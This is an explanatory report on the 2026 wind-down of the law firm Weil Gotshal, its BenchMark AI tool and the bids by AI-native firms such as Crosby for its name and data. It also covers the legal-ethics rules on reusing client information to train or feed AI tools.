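Aiello's first weeks at Cravath suggest how quickly a partner can get work after changing firms. By November 24 he had a role in a $41 billion acquisition involving Sanofi, the French drug company, according to LawFuel's *Michael Aiello Lands $41 Billion Sanofi Deal After Weil Exit* (2026). Cravath is also a leading merger firm, so the client may have valued the firm as well as Aiello.

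### What BenchMark did

Weil's AI tool, BenchMark, helped litigators prepare for a particular judge. (Benchmark, the company that Harvey bought in July, makes software for a different purpose.) According to the August announcement (Google Cloud, 2026), the tool analyzed a judge's public record, including opinions, hearing transcripts and rulings from the bench, for patterns that might affect a case. Weil's lawyers built it with LASER, the firm's in-house AI development group.

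Suppose Weil is defending a company whose shareholders claim it misled them, and wants the judge to dismiss the case before the expensive exchange of documents begins. An associate could read the judge's earlier rulings on such requests, but might not have time to read years of hearing transcripts too. A tool like BenchMark could search both and show that the judge often asks whether executives sold shares before the bad news, and tends to dismiss cases in which they didn't. If the client's executives hadn't sold shares, the lawyers would put that point first.

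Such patterns can mislead when there are few rulings. If a judge has dismissed 12 of 20 similar cases, the rate is 60%, but the judge's underlying tendency could easily be nearer 40% or 75%. The 20 cases also differed in strength. The transcripts may therefore be more useful than the percentages, because a lawyer can read what worried the judge and prepare an answer.

Weil reported on its website that Caroline Zalka, its head of securities litigation, called BenchMark "incredibly powerful" and said litigators were using it in cases throughout the firm. Weil published no figures on how many lawyers used it, how much time it saved or whether its predictions came true, and is unlikely to publish any now that it is closing.

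BenchMark used court records that another firm could collect to build a similar tool, while Kirkland's Fund Formation Engine draws on confidential deals. Weil's advantage came from how its litigators had designed the analysis, and perhaps from having the tool first.

### The agreement with Google

Under the August agreement, Weil became one of the first law firms to use Gemini Enterprise for Legal, a version of Google's AI platform for legal work. Weil got early access to new features and helped shape the product, much as Freshfields does with Anthropic. The firm also planned to keep using other companies' models. Andrew Simon, Weil's chief AI and innovation officer, said no single model or platform would solve every legal problem.

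The announcement gave no price or duration. Gemini is Google's product, so Weil had a license rather than an asset it could sell. Google can presumably keep any improvements that Weil's lawyers suggested and offer them to the firms that hired those lawyers. Latham and Freshfields are also developing AI with a vendor, and they run the same risk that the vendor will keep the product if the law firm fails.

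### Why the software gave partners little reason to stay

News of Aiello's resignation came 17 days after Weil announced BenchMark. Even an excellent tool could hardly have changed a partner's plans that quickly, and BenchMark was for litigators. Aiello and many of the others who left early worked on mergers, private equity deals and funds, which rarely come before a judge.

Almost every large US firm has AI, so a partner who left Weil could expect similar tools elsewhere. Suppose a rival offered $8 million to a partner who earned $5.6 million at Weil. To keep that partner, Weil's AI would have to be worth $2.4 million a year more to them than the rival's AI, or bring in enough extra profit for Weil to match the offer. Nothing suggests that it came close to doing either.

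Weil is still a weak test of whether AI can ever keep partners at a firm. A fund partner who left Kirkland would lose access to its private negotiating records and might serve clients less well for a while. That could make some partners hesitate to leave, but it would not stop their clients from following them. Kirkland's high pay already gives partners a stronger reason to stay.

### What became of BenchMark

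The wind-down committee now controls BenchMark and must get as much as it can for Weil's assets. Several AI companies, including Crosby, have expressed interest in parts of the firm. As of November 26, none had said whether it wanted BenchMark or LASER's code, according to LawFuel's *Weil Built the AI But Its Partners Didn’t Stay to Use It* (2026).

The tool should be easier to sell than client files because it analyzes public court records. The committee would still have to remove anything confidential that litigators had typed into it, such as questions about a client's case. A buyer would get the code and perhaps the collected records, but would need engineers to maintain the tool and litigators to judge whether the patterns it found made sense. The buyer could hire some of these people from Weil if it reached them before other employers did.

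## What Crosby and its rivals wanted to buy from Weil

Crosby made the first known bid for parts of Weil. It is an AI-native law firm, meaning one founded around AI software, and has more than 50 lawyers. Crosby reviews routine business contracts, while Weil was known for mergers and bankruptcies, so it is not obvious why Crosby wanted Weil's files.

### How Crosby works

Ryan Daniels, a lawyer, and John Sarihan, a former engineering manager at the payments company Ramp, founded Crosby in New York as two linked businesses. Crosby Legal PLLC is a law firm, and Crosby Legal, Inc. is an ordinary company that supplies its technology, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Raises $5.8m Seed For ‘Hybrid AI Law Firm’*. The split appears to be a way around the ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms, because outside investors can hold shares in the technology company while lawyers own the law firm.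 The law firm presumably pays for the software, though not with a share of its legal fees.

This structure let Crosby raise money that a partnership like Weil could not. It raised $5.8 million in June 2025 and another $20 million that October, from investors that included the California law firm Cooley, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Hybrid AI Law Firm, Crosby, Raises $20m* (2025). It raised a further $60 million in March 2026, bringing the total to about $85 million.

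The founders used the March announcement to criticize large law firms. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby on Big Law R&D, Legora 100, TR + HotShot, Legal Innovators* (2026) quotes them as saying that the hundred largest firms in America had made $69 billion in profit the year before and paid "every cent" of it to their partners. That is a little unfair, because the firms' spending on technology had already been deducted from those profits.

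In *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, a podcast by Crosby investor Sequoia Capital, Crosby's founders described how a contract moves through the firm. A typical client is a fast-growing software company whose customer has sent back a master services agreement, the contract that sets the general terms for all work between two companies, with a dozen changes. A salesperson posts the document in Slack and tags Crosby. An AI agent acting as a paralegal sorts the request and assigns it to a lawyer. Other agents make the standard changes, flag common problems and suggest edits. The lawyer settles the wording, and the AI writes comments explaining each change to the other side. Crosby found that a good explanation can save a round of negotiation.

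Crosby's median contract review took 58 minutes in June 2025. The company needed 173 days to review its first 1,000 contracts, but by October 2025 it was reviewing that many every three weeks.

The founders kept lawyers in charge of the wording partly because the models of the time handled small differences poorly. Daniels gave the example of "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable", which are nearly the same to a model but mean different things to a lawyer. Models have since improved a great deal, so this may matter less now. Crosby also carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for its work, and Daniels doubted the business could exist otherwise.

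Crosby charges by the document, a form of value-based pricing, so it has to predict how often a contract will come back with more changes. If it sets a price that covers two rounds of review and the negotiation takes five, it may lose money.

### The bid of October 29

Crosby submitted its bid on Thursday, October 29, 2026, the day after Weil's leaders recommended closing the firm and 12 days before the partners voted to do so. The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal* first reported the bid, citing a person familiar with it. According to 董's Chinese summary of that report, *百年律所Weil Gotshal轰然倒塌，AI初创公司Crosby递交收购意向书*, Crosby asked for internal data, trademarks and the brand, and hoped to recruit some of Weil's lawyers. TechCrunch confirmed the bid the next day. Later articles, such as PYMNTS's *AI Law Firm Crosby Bids for Weil Gotshal’s Name and Data*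 (November 13, 2026), describe the same offer.

Neither side has disclosed the price. According to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle What Is Left of Weil Gotshal* (2026), all the money Crosby has raised equals roughly 4% of Weil's 2025 revenue. But Crosby was not trying to buy the business that earned that revenue, most of which depended on partners who were leaving. It could probably afford a few million dollars for a name and some files. It might also offer shares in its technology company, though Weil's creditors would surely prefer cash. 董 puts Crosby's latest valuation at $400 million, so 1% of the company would be worth $4 million on paper.

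Crosby has not explained how it would use the data. The Chinese summary singles out merger agreement templates and successive drafts of negotiated contracts, as long as they are not specific to a client, and suggests Crosby could use them for fine-tuning.

### What negotiation drafts could teach a model

AI developers have already trained models on many finished contracts. US public companies must attach important contracts to their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them in a database called EDGAR. Daniels called EDGAR the best data set available, but said that AI developers had overused it and that its contracts suit large companies better than small ones.

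A finished contract also leaves out how the two sides reached agreement. In this invented example, Weil represents a company that has agreed to sell itself for $2 billion. The two sides are negotiating the fee the company must pay if it abandons the deal for a better offer, and how many days the original buyer gets to match that offer.

| Version | Written by | Fee | Days to match |
|---|---|---|---|
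| First draft | Buyer's lawyers | 4% ($80 million) | 5 |
| Second draft | Weil | 2.5% ($50 million) | 2 |
| Third draft | Buyer's lawyers | 3% ($60 million) | 5 |
| Signed agreement | Both sides | 3% ($60 million) | 4 |

The public sees only the last row. When shareholders have to vote on a merger, companies usually publish a history of the talks, but it seldom follows individual clauses from draft to draft. A model trained on signed agreements can learn that 3% and four days are common terms. A model trained on the drafts could also learn that the buyer gave up $20 million of the fee in one round but held firm on the five days until the end. With enough similar deals, it might predict which demands a buyer will drop, and advise a lawyer to accept the fee and press for a shorter matching period.

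Drafts are easy to turn into examples for fine-tuning because they pair the buyer's version of each clause with Weil's revision. If Weil had kept the drafts from 1,000 deals, and its lawyers had revised 30 clauses in each of four rounds per deal, those drafts would yield 120,000 examples.

Templates offer fewer examples but are better organized. They contain the wording a firm prefers to start with. Firms often keep them with a playbook, a set of instructions on which changes to accept, which to refuse and what compromises to offer. A lawyer could give a model the playbook through retrieval on the first day.

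Much of the drafts' content would be worthless, however. Anderson and Manns found that lawyers often rewrite merger agreements without changing much of substance. A model trained on those revisions might learn to make pointless changes, which would lengthen the negotiations that Crosby promises to shorten. The drafts also omit the reasons for each concession. The buyer in the example may have lowered the fee because the seller's chief executive agreed to a lower price over the phone. Emails might record the reason, but they are full of client confidences.

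Another difficulty, Sarihan said in the Sequoia podcast, is that two lawyers at the same firm can disagree about the right answer, so he preferred to train a model to match one lawyer, whose decisions are at least consistent. Weil's archive mixes the habits of hundreds of lawyers, so Crosby would want to know who wrote each draft, and ideally to hire that person. Sarihan also thought a company gained more from having an expert in the office than from buying a data set, but he was talking about data that contract lawyers label for a fee, whereas Weil's drafts come from real negotiations.

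The bid fits Crosby's plans for its own models fairly well. In March 2026 Daniels said that Crosby relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with carefully chosen context, and expected to begin its own fine-tuning within roughly 18 months, according to TBPN Digest's *Crosby raises $60M Series B and crosses $1B in client contracts* (2026). Part of the $60 million Series B was to pay for a research team. Crosby had already tried reinforcement fine-tuning on the comments that explain its edits. In this method, a developer scores a model's answers and trains it to earn higher scores.

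Merger documents fit Crosby's current work much less well. In the podcast, Daniels listed nondisclosure agreements, master services agreements and data processing agreements as Crosby's main business. He guessed that a master services agreement was 80 times as complex as a nondisclosure agreement, and a merger agreement 1,000 times. Knowing how a buyer makes concessions on a $60 million fee will not help much with a two-page nondisclosure agreement. Weil's servers must also hold many ordinary commercial contracts, but Crosby gets thousands of those from its own clients every year, along with the other side's responses.

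Crosby would therefore gain most from the merger files if it wanted to move into mergers. Its wish to hire Weil's lawyers suggests that it does, since it would need people who could check a model's work on mergers and whom clients would trust to handle them. There is some evidence on how much fine-tuning on a firm's own files improves a model.

### What Weil's name is worth without its lawyers

A failed retailer's name can keep much of its value because the new owner can buy similar goods from the same factories and sell them under that name. Weil, by contrast, sold the work of particular lawyers, whom clients can follow to other firms. The large clients who know Weil's name best also know where its partners went, so they have the least reason to be impressed when Crosby uses it.

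Weil's name might matter more to Crosby's own clients. Daniels describes legal work as a "credence good", economists' term for something whose quality the buyer has trouble judging. Even an experienced chief executive often cannot tell whether a contract review was good, so buyers look for other signs of quality, such as a 95-year-old name. A startup's founder may never have met a Weil partner but may know that the firm handled the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy. The name could also reassure the other side's lawyers when they receive edits from a company they have never heard of.

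But the Weil name could also cause problems for a buyer. Since October, many people have come to know Weil as the firm that fell apart in a few weeks. Clients who hire "Weil" may feel misled when they discover that none of its well-known lawyers work there, and legal ethics rules restrict misleading names.

The name would be more convincing if many of Weil's lawyers came with it, so Crosby had a reason to act before rivals hired them. Crosby could plausibly recruit some younger lawyers who had no offer from a large firm or were curious about AI. Hiring thirty of them would increase its legal staff by more than half, but they would not be the lawyers who built Weil's reputation.

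### Scissero and Vetta

Two other AI-native firms, Scissero and Vetta, soon showed interest in Weil, though neither appears to have asked for its name. Crosby, Scissero and Vetta had all spoken to Weil lawyers about jobs, according to *Nu cirkulerar AI-byråerna över Weils kvarlevor* (Johansson, 2026).

| Firm | Main business | What it wanted besides lawyers | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosby | Routine contracts for fast-growing companies | Name, trademarks and unspecified internal data | Bid on October 29 |
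| Scissero | Legal services that combine software and lawyers | DealVision 360, knowledge systems and deal data | Formal expression of interest on November 1 |
| Vetta | Private equity deals | Precedent documents, playbooks, knowledge systems and related technology | Interest reported on November 2 |

Scissero, a British firm with offices in London and New York, mainly wanted DealVision 360, Weil's platform for deals. Mathias Strasser, Scissero's founder and chief executive, said his firm already had a database of contract clauses, market practice and negotiating strategies, and that Weil's data could speed up its work on automated drafting and negotiation, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI-byråerna slåss om Weils kvarlevor*. Scissero had bought from a troubled company before. In December 2025 it took over the managed legal services business of Robin AI, a contract software startup that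 had laid off staff and failed to raise money, according to *Scissero Acquires Robin AI’s Managed Legal Services Amid Reported Insolvency Pressures*.

Johansson reports that Scissero was considering buying either Weil's technology and data or an AI tool developed using Weil's deal data. The tool would be less flexible, because Scissero could not reorganize the records or use them to train a different model. But a tool that answers questions with averages, such as the usual fee in deals above $1 billion, might reveal much less about individual clients than the records would.

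Strasser also wanted to build a new practice around Weil's deal lawyers, and had spoken to a few private equity firms about financing it. This is the most ambitious of the three plans because it would try to rebuild part of Weil's business, not just use what was left behind. It also depends the most on the lawyers themselves. A private equity client might send a $2 billion purchase to a new firm if it already trusts a partner there, but the firm's ownership of DealVision 360 will not persuade it to.

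Vetta's field was the closest match to Weil's. Nic Vetta, a former Latham & Watkins lawyer, launched the London firm in September 2026 to work on private equity deals, one of Weil's strongest areas. A firm that young has hardly any precedent documents of its own. Weil's documents would save Vetta's lawyers from writing templates from scratch, even if the firm never trained a model on them. The firm promised recruits "no billable hour targets and no leverage pyramid to feed". The pyramid is the large number of associates whose hours support each partner's income. Nic Vetta expects more leading partners to ask whether they need a large firm behind them.

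Strasser accepted that a buyer would have to consider know-how, aggregated market data and confidential client documents separately, and might need clients' consent for some of them. The bidders still seemed confident that they could use templates with no client information in them. Such templates are probably the easiest part of the archive to sell, but also the part other large firms are most likely to have already in some form.

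### The auction for Spirit Airlines' data

No one has published a price for Weil's data, so LawFuel compares it with the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a US budget airline that stopped flying on May 2, 2026. Google won a bankruptcy auction for those records in August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data, bid $7.5 million. In September another such startup, Micro1, offered $12.5 million, according to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*.

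The records include about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 20.6 million shared documents and 175,658 employee records going back to 1986. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) calculates that Google bid about 1.7 cents per email or chat message. An AI developer probably wants the records because they show how ordinary office work gets done. When a flight is canceled, for example, the messages may record who noticed the problem, whom they asked for help and what solved it. Such records are rare in published text and could help train agents to do similar tasks.

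At 1.7 cents each, 100 million Weil emails would bring in only $1.7 million. A merger draft that a senior partner corrected by hand should be worth far more than a chat about a late crew bus, at least to a company that wants to automate legal work. But fewer companies want to do that, and the three known bidders have much less money than Google. A $10 million price would be about 12% of what Crosby has raised. It would be a small sum to Weil's creditors, less than two days of the firm's 2025 revenue.

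The Spirit sale also shows how hard it is to hide the people in such records. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*, Google chooses and pays the company that removes identities, and the removal must preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If software replaces a pilot's name with a code, the same code has to appear in all of that pilot's emails and timesheets. This makes the data more useful for training, but someone who recognizes the pilot in one message can find the rest. Merger drafts have a similar weakness, because an outsider could identify the companies in a well-known deal from the price, date and industry even if every name were removed.

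The Spirit sale has also been slow. King (2026) reported in *Google Bid $10 Million For Spirit Airlines' Corporate Data To Train AI* that when Google won the auction, the bankruptcy court was due to rule in early September. The judge still had not approved the sale by November 11. Weil's committee could sell faster while the firm stays out of bankruptcy. It could also keep the price private, which would leave the Spirit auction as the main public benchmark for such data.

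### Where the bids stand

No one had reported a sale of Weil's name, data or technology by November 26, 2026. Crosby and Scissero approached Weil while its partners were still deciding whether to dissolve the firm. The wind-down committee now decides whether to sell, and it has not said publicly whether it is negotiating with any of the three firms or has received other offers.

The three firms wanted partly different things, so the committee could sell them different assets. Only Crosby is known to want the name, which the committee can sell just once. The committee could license the same templates and playbooks to all three, though each would pay less for documents its competitors also had.

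Waiting will not raise the price, because deal terms change from year to year and the lawyers who could explain the archive are starting work elsewhere. But a quick sale would be risky if the committee had not first separated the firm's own know-how from its clients' documents. In LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026), published after the committee took over, John Bowie warns that confidentiality, legal privilege and contracts could severely limit what any buyer can acquire or use.

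## What a law firm may do with its clients' information

Kirkland's platform and the bids for Weil's archive both depend on what lawyers learned while working for particular clients. Each state's rules of professional conduct limit what lawyers can do with that information, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practice. Illinois, where Kirkland has its headquarters, closely follows the American Bar Association's Model Rules. New York, where Weil has its headquarters and Kirkland has a large office, departs from the Model Rules in ways that affect both firms.

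### Revealing information and using it

Model Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation without the client's informed consent. The main exception is for disclosures the client has implicitly authorized by asking for the work, such as telling the other side what the client will pay. According to the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), an ethics opinion on email discussion groups, the rule covers even transcripts of public hearings, and usually the client's identity.

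Different rules apply to a lawyer who uses information without revealing it. Model Rule 1.8(b) forbids using a current client's information to that client's disadvantage, and Rule 1.9(c) does the same for former clients unless the information has become generally known. Harmless uses are allowed. In the association's example, a lawyer who, while working for one client, learns how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge to help another. The ban on disclosure never expires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*.

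New York protects less information but restricts its use more. Under the New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), information is confidential if disclosing it would probably embarrass or harm the client, if the client has asked the lawyer to keep it confidential, or if it is covered by attorney-client privilege, which prevents a court from forcing lawyers or clients to disclose the legal advice that passed between them. Lawyers' legal knowledge and information generally known in the trade are ordinarily not confidential. If a lawyer finds a useful court ruling while working on one client's case, that client cannot stop the lawyer from citing it for someone else, according to New York Legal Ethics' *NYSBA Proposed Rules of Professional Conduct*.

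A New York lawyer may not use a client's confidential information for the lawyer's own advantage or a third person's, even if the client suffers no harm. If a client plans to develop several plots of land, for example, the lawyer cannot advise another client to buy the plot next door unless the first client consents.

The rules are less clear about former clients. New York's Rule 1.9(c) bans only uses of their information that harm them, but the State Bar's comment on Rule 1.6 extends the broader ban to them too. The courts adopted the rules and not the comments, so a lawyer who relied on Rule 1.9(c) would have a good argument but would be taking a risk. This matters to Weil because all of its clients are becoming former clients.

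### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

The association's main guidance on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, published on July 29, 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* treats it as the current standard, and the association does not appear to have replaced it. The opinion interprets the Model Rules and does not bind state courts. California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania had issued their own guidance before the opinion was published, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*.

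On confidentiality, the association was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which keep what lawyers enter and may draw on it in later answers. It concluded that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter information about that client's work into such a tool, even one that only people at the firm can use. A colleague on another matter might receive the information in an answer, fail to realize it is confidential, and pass it on to a different client.

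To get a client's informed consent, the lawyer has to explain why the firm wants to use the AI tool, which information is at risk, and how others might use that information against the client. A general clause about AI in the firm's standard client contract is not enough.

This concern clearly applies to a model fine-tuned on clients' drafts, but not to retrieval from a client's own files for that client's own work. A fixed model connected to a growing library of lawyer-approved clauses falls between the two. The model does not change, but the next client's lawyer may still receive wording from the last client's deal. The association's reasoning depends on whether information can pass from one client's matter to another's, so a firm should take the same care with the library as with a fine-tuned model. Kirkland says its fund engine improves with use, so the firm probably needs either informed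 consent or a reliable way to remove client information from what the engine keeps.

### When one client's terms can inform advice to another

Suppose Kirkland represents two private equity managers, Larch and Rowan. A pension fund asked Larch for a fee discount and dropped the demand in the last week of negotiations. Rowan is now negotiating with the same pension fund, and Rowan's lawyer finds Larch's records on the platform.

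The lawyer needs Larch's consent to tell Rowan that the pension fund gave in to Larch. Leaving out Larch's name may not help, because Rowan may know which other managers raised money from that pension fund. Under the Model Rules, the lawyer could advise Rowan to hold firm without saying why, provided this did not hurt Larch, as it might if Larch and Rowan were competing for the same pension money. In New York, if Larch had asked Kirkland to keep its terms confidential, the lawyer would need Larch's consent even to give that unexplained advice, because it uses Larch's information for Rowan's advantage.

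General advice is much safer. A lawyer who has dealt with dozens of pension funds can tell Rowan that they often drop such demands near the end. Nobody expects lawyers to forget that kind of professional experience when they change clients. Before AI, lawyers gave such advice from memory, but software can list which investor dropped which clause, for whom and on what date. Answers that specific would make Kirkland's platform most useful, but they would also be the hardest to defend legally, because they look more like information from a client's file than legal knowledge.

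Lawyers in the same firm may generally share a client's information with each other unless the client has told them to restrict it to particular people. Kirkland can therefore store many clients' documents in one system, which is useful because more than 1,000 of its lawyers support the funds group, according to Bloomberg Law. But a lawyer who is allowed to see a client's document isn't automatically allowed to use it for someone else.

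Some internal barriers are compulsory. If a firm hires a lawyer who worked for the other side in one of its matters and knows confidential information relevant to it, New York's Rule 1.10 requires the firm to keep that lawyer off the matter. The firm must tell its staff about the restriction, block the flow of information, give the lawyer no part of the fee and notify the former client in writing. If the matter is a lawsuit in which the lawyer had a leading role, these steps are not enough, and the firm needs the former client's consent. Kirkland will have to check for such conflicts among the 40 lawyers arriving from Weil in January, and its platform will have to enforce any barriers.

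To enforce an information barrier, the software should check a lawyer's permissions before it searches. If a model reads a document the lawyer isn't allowed to see, the barrier holds only if the model leaves the contents out of its answer.

Averages can also reveal information about individual deals. Suppose the platform shows that termination fees in three clients' deals averaged 3%. A lawyer who worked on two of those deals, with fees of 2.5% and 3%, could work out that the third fee was 3.5%. Kirkland could reduce this risk by showing an average only when it covers at least ten deals.

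A firm can do more with its clients' information if they consent. The American Bar Association says that lawyers usually cannot treat silence as consent, and that consent given at the start of a job is valid only if the client understood the material risks. A firm could sensibly let clients choose whether to keep their documents out of the platform, allow their use only in averages, or let lawyers reuse clauses with the names removed. Many private equity clients might agree to share their data because they would benefit from other clients' data, but a client with unusually good terms has more to lose by sharing. Kirkland does not appear to have said publicly what it asks clients to accept.

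### Outside companies and Kirkland's client data

Kirkland says its outside technology partners will not have access to confidential client data, according to Private Equity Wire. That is stricter than the rules require. New York's Rule 1.6(c) requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access, and what is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is, and what better protection would cost. Law firms routinely send client documents to outside companies for storage or for review in lawsuits.

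The promise is hard to keep because most of Kirkland's dedicated AI engineers came from partner companies in June. They can build and test software with fictional funds and published contracts, while Kirkland's own staff test it on real files. This is harder when a fault appears only with one client's side letter, because an outside engineer would have to fix it from a colleague's description.

Kirkland has also not defined "access". Palantir's software might process a document every day without Palantir's staff ever opening it. If Kirkland sends passages to a commercial foundation model, the developer's computers handle them at least briefly, although a contract can forbid the developer from storing them or training on them. Kirkland could avoid this by running models on its own chips. It is also unclear whether the promise covers client documents once someone has removed the names.

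### Who owns files, templates and unfinished work

A closing firm has to decide what it owns before it can sell anything. In *Sage Realty v. Proskauer Rose* (1997), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that a client who has paid its lawyers is presumptively entitled to the whole file, including drafts and most internal memos. The firm may withhold papers it owes someone else a duty to keep secret, and some papers meant only for internal use, such as lawyers' candid assessments of the client. A firm can generally keep copies of the rest, but that does not entitle it to sell them.

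A law firm generally owns the templates its lawyers write, such as a blank merger agreement. Once the lawyers have removed every client's facts, what remains is mostly legal knowledge. The New York State Bar Association notes, however, that a client and lawyer can agree to give the client rights in a particular piece of research. Some private equity clients also insist on their own standard forms, and Weil does not own those forms just because it has copies on its servers. The wind-down committee would therefore need to find out where each template came from.

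Weil also cannot sell its clients or their unfinished work, because of a 2014 ruling about two dissolved firms, Thelen and Coudert Brothers. The firms' bankruptcy trustees claimed the profits from hourly work that former partners had taken to new firms. The trustees relied on the "unfinished business" doctrine, which treats matters still open when a partnership dissolves as the partnership's property. A federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals whether the doctrine covered hourly work.

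The court ruled that it did not. Hughes Hubbard's *New York Court of Appeals Shuts the Door on Unfinished Business Litigation* quotes the court as writing, "A law firm does not own a client or an engagement." Clients can hire and fire lawyers whenever they like, so the court considered future hourly fees too speculative to be property, according to New York Appellate Digest (2014). Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NY Court of Appeals to Bankruptcy Trustees* (2014) notes that a federal judge applying California law had reached the same conclusion three weeks earlier in a case about another failed firm, Heller Ehrman.

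Under this ruling, if a partner's team did 400 hours of work on a merger at Weil and 600 at Cravath, all at $1,500 an hour, Weil's committee can collect $600,000 and Cravath keeps $900,000. The ruling also made it safer for rivals to hire Weil's partners while the firm was failing, since no trustee could later claim the profits from the partners' hourly work at their new firms.

*Thelen* was about fees, but it might also affect the sale of data. The court wrote that New York courts had never suggested a firm owned anything "with respect to a client matter" except unpaid fees for past work. Taken literally, that would cast doubt on whether Weil owns the drafts from its deals. A former client who objected to a sale would certainly quote that sentence, but the judges were not considering drafts or databases, so a court could easily decide that it doesn't apply to them.

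### What Crosby could buy

New York's Rule 1.17 lets a lawyer or firm sell a whole law practice on retirement, but only to lawyers or law firms. The buyer and seller must write to every client, and a client who does not object within 90 days is presumed to consent to the transfer of its file. The buyer must offer to take on every client, including the unprofitable ones.

Crosby's law firm could be a buyer under this rule, but Weil's closure does not fit the rule well. Many of Weil's partners still practice in New York City, so they have not retired in the sense the rule requires, and clients are free to follow them. Even after a valid sale, a client's silence would let Crosby take over the client's file to represent that client, but it would not be informed consent to train a model that serves other people.

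If Crosby bought only templates and software, Rule 1.17 would not apply, because that is not the sale of a practice. Clients' silence would then not count as consent, so Weil would need their actual consent before handing over any protected client information.

The ban on nonlawyer ownership limits what Crosby's technology company could buy. The company could buy code, templates and a trademark, because outside investors can own all three. It could not own a revived Weil that gave legal advice, or take a percentage of that firm's legal fees. Selling client files to Crosby's law firm instead would not avoid the confidentiality rules, because its lawyers are also outsiders to Weil's clients.

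The name raises two further problems. Under US trademark law, an owner can transfer a trademark only with the goodwill of the business it identifies. Most of Weil's goodwill is leaving with its lawyers, so someone could challenge the sale of the name alone. New York's Rule 7.5 also forbids misleading firm names. In its comments on Model Rule 7.1, the American Bar Association treats a name as misleading if it implies a connection with a dead lawyer who was never a member of the firm, and the three men in Weil's name died long ago. Crosby's lawyers would have a much better case for practicing as "Weil" if they had taken over a real part of the old firm, with its lawyers and clients. Crosby might find it easier to put the name on a software product.

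### The papers of one merger

In the hypothetical $2 billion sale, Weil represented the seller, and the two sides agreed on a 3% termination fee and four days to match a rival offer. The table sorts the main documents from that sale by who has the best claim to them.

| Papers | Status | Could Weil's committee sell them? | Could Weil have trained its own model on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement and shareholder documents filed with the SEC | Public | Yes, but anyone can download them for free | Yes |
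| Board papers, financial forecasts, and emails between the seller and Weil | Client-owned | Only with the client's consent | Only with the client's consent |
| Blank template, checklist and playbook | Firm-owned | Yes, once they contain no client information | Yes |
| Successive drafts with each side's changes | Disputed | Probably only with consent | Probably only with consent, if the model serves other clients |
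| Weil's internal notes on why the seller made each concession | Disputed | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| Entry in Weil's deal database | Disputed | Perhaps, as part of a large group of deals | Probably, if nobody can trace an answer to the deal |

Weil may also hold documents that the buyer supplied under a confidentiality agreement. The documents belong to the buyer, and such agreements often require the seller and its lawyers to return or destroy them.

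Crosby reportedly wanted drafts as well as templates, and the drafts are the hardest papers to classify. Weil's lawyers wrote much of the text, and the other side has already seen it. But the papers the client won in *Sage Realty* included drafts, and drafts show what the seller asked for and gave up. The internal notes are even more sensitive. Even if Weil could withhold some of them from the client, it would have no right to show them to Crosby.

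Consent may be hard to get because the seller now belongs to the buyer it negotiated against. In *Great Hill* (2013), a Delaware court held that control of an acquired company's privileged communications, including those about the merger, passes to the merged company unless the agreement provides otherwise. New York's Court of Appeals had decided in *Tekni-Plex* (1996) that control of communications about the merger stayed with the old owners. Depending on which state's law applied, the committee might have to ask for consent from the buyer, whose negotiating tactics the drafts reveal, or from the seller's former owners. If the seller was a listed company, those owners were its shareholders, who perhaps numbered in the thousands.

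### Whether removing names is enough

Even without the companies' names, the terms in the drafts could identify the deal. Suppose a public database holds 3,000 signed merger agreements. Sixty of them might have a price close to $2 billion, and 15 of those might also have a 3% fee. If only one of the 15 has a four-day matching period, anyone with the drafts can use the database to identify the seller and read the private history of its negotiations.

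Someone could identify the deal even faster from its wording. The last draft is nearly the same as the published agreement, so a search for one unusual sentence might find the published version in seconds, even if the price and date were removed from the draft.

Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may not share an anonymous account of a client's matter if a reader is reasonably likely to work out who the client is or what the situation was, at the time or later. The American Bar Association warns that the risk is greater when the matter has been in the news or the readers belong to a small, specialized legal community. Both are true of large mergers. New York's comment mentions only the client's identity, but Weil's drafts could fail that narrower test too.

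Weil could make the drafts safer by splitting them into separate clauses, rewording each one, rounding the numbers and removing anything that shows which clauses came from the same deal. An example might then show only that a buyer asked for a fee of about 4%, the seller offered about 2.5%, and they agreed on about 3%. Hundreds of deals could match that. But a model trained on such examples couldn't learn how the buyer's demands on the fee and the matching period were connected, which was much of what made the drafts worth buying.

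Selling even perfectly anonymous data might violate New York's rules, which forbid a lawyer to use a client's confidential information for the lawyer's own advantage. A sale would raise money for Weil's creditors and perhaps its partners. The committee could reply that examples nobody can trace are no longer confidential information, or that the text of Rule 1.9(c) forbids only uses that harm former clients. Both arguments are reasonable, but the committee would be relying on them to sell data that might bring in only a few million dollars. It could instead ask a few dozen clients for permission, but Weil's former partners might not help, because they have little reason to create another competitor.

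## Whether a firm's own knowledge makes its AI better

A law firm has little reason to test the limits of its ethics rules over old drafts unless those drafts would improve its AI. Kirkland and Crosby both assume that private knowledge does this. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Every law firm can buy the same foundation models.
2. Nobody can buy what a firm has learned from its own work.
3. AI can apply that knowledge to far more work than the partners who hold it could.
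4. The firm that owns the knowledge therefore gains a lasting advantage.

In its account of the fund engine, Kirkland & Ellis calls its institutional knowledge "the real competitive advantage". Nicole Bradick of Factor, a legal services company, went further and told Bloomberg Law that the only thing that will matter in future is how a firm extracts and uses what its people know.

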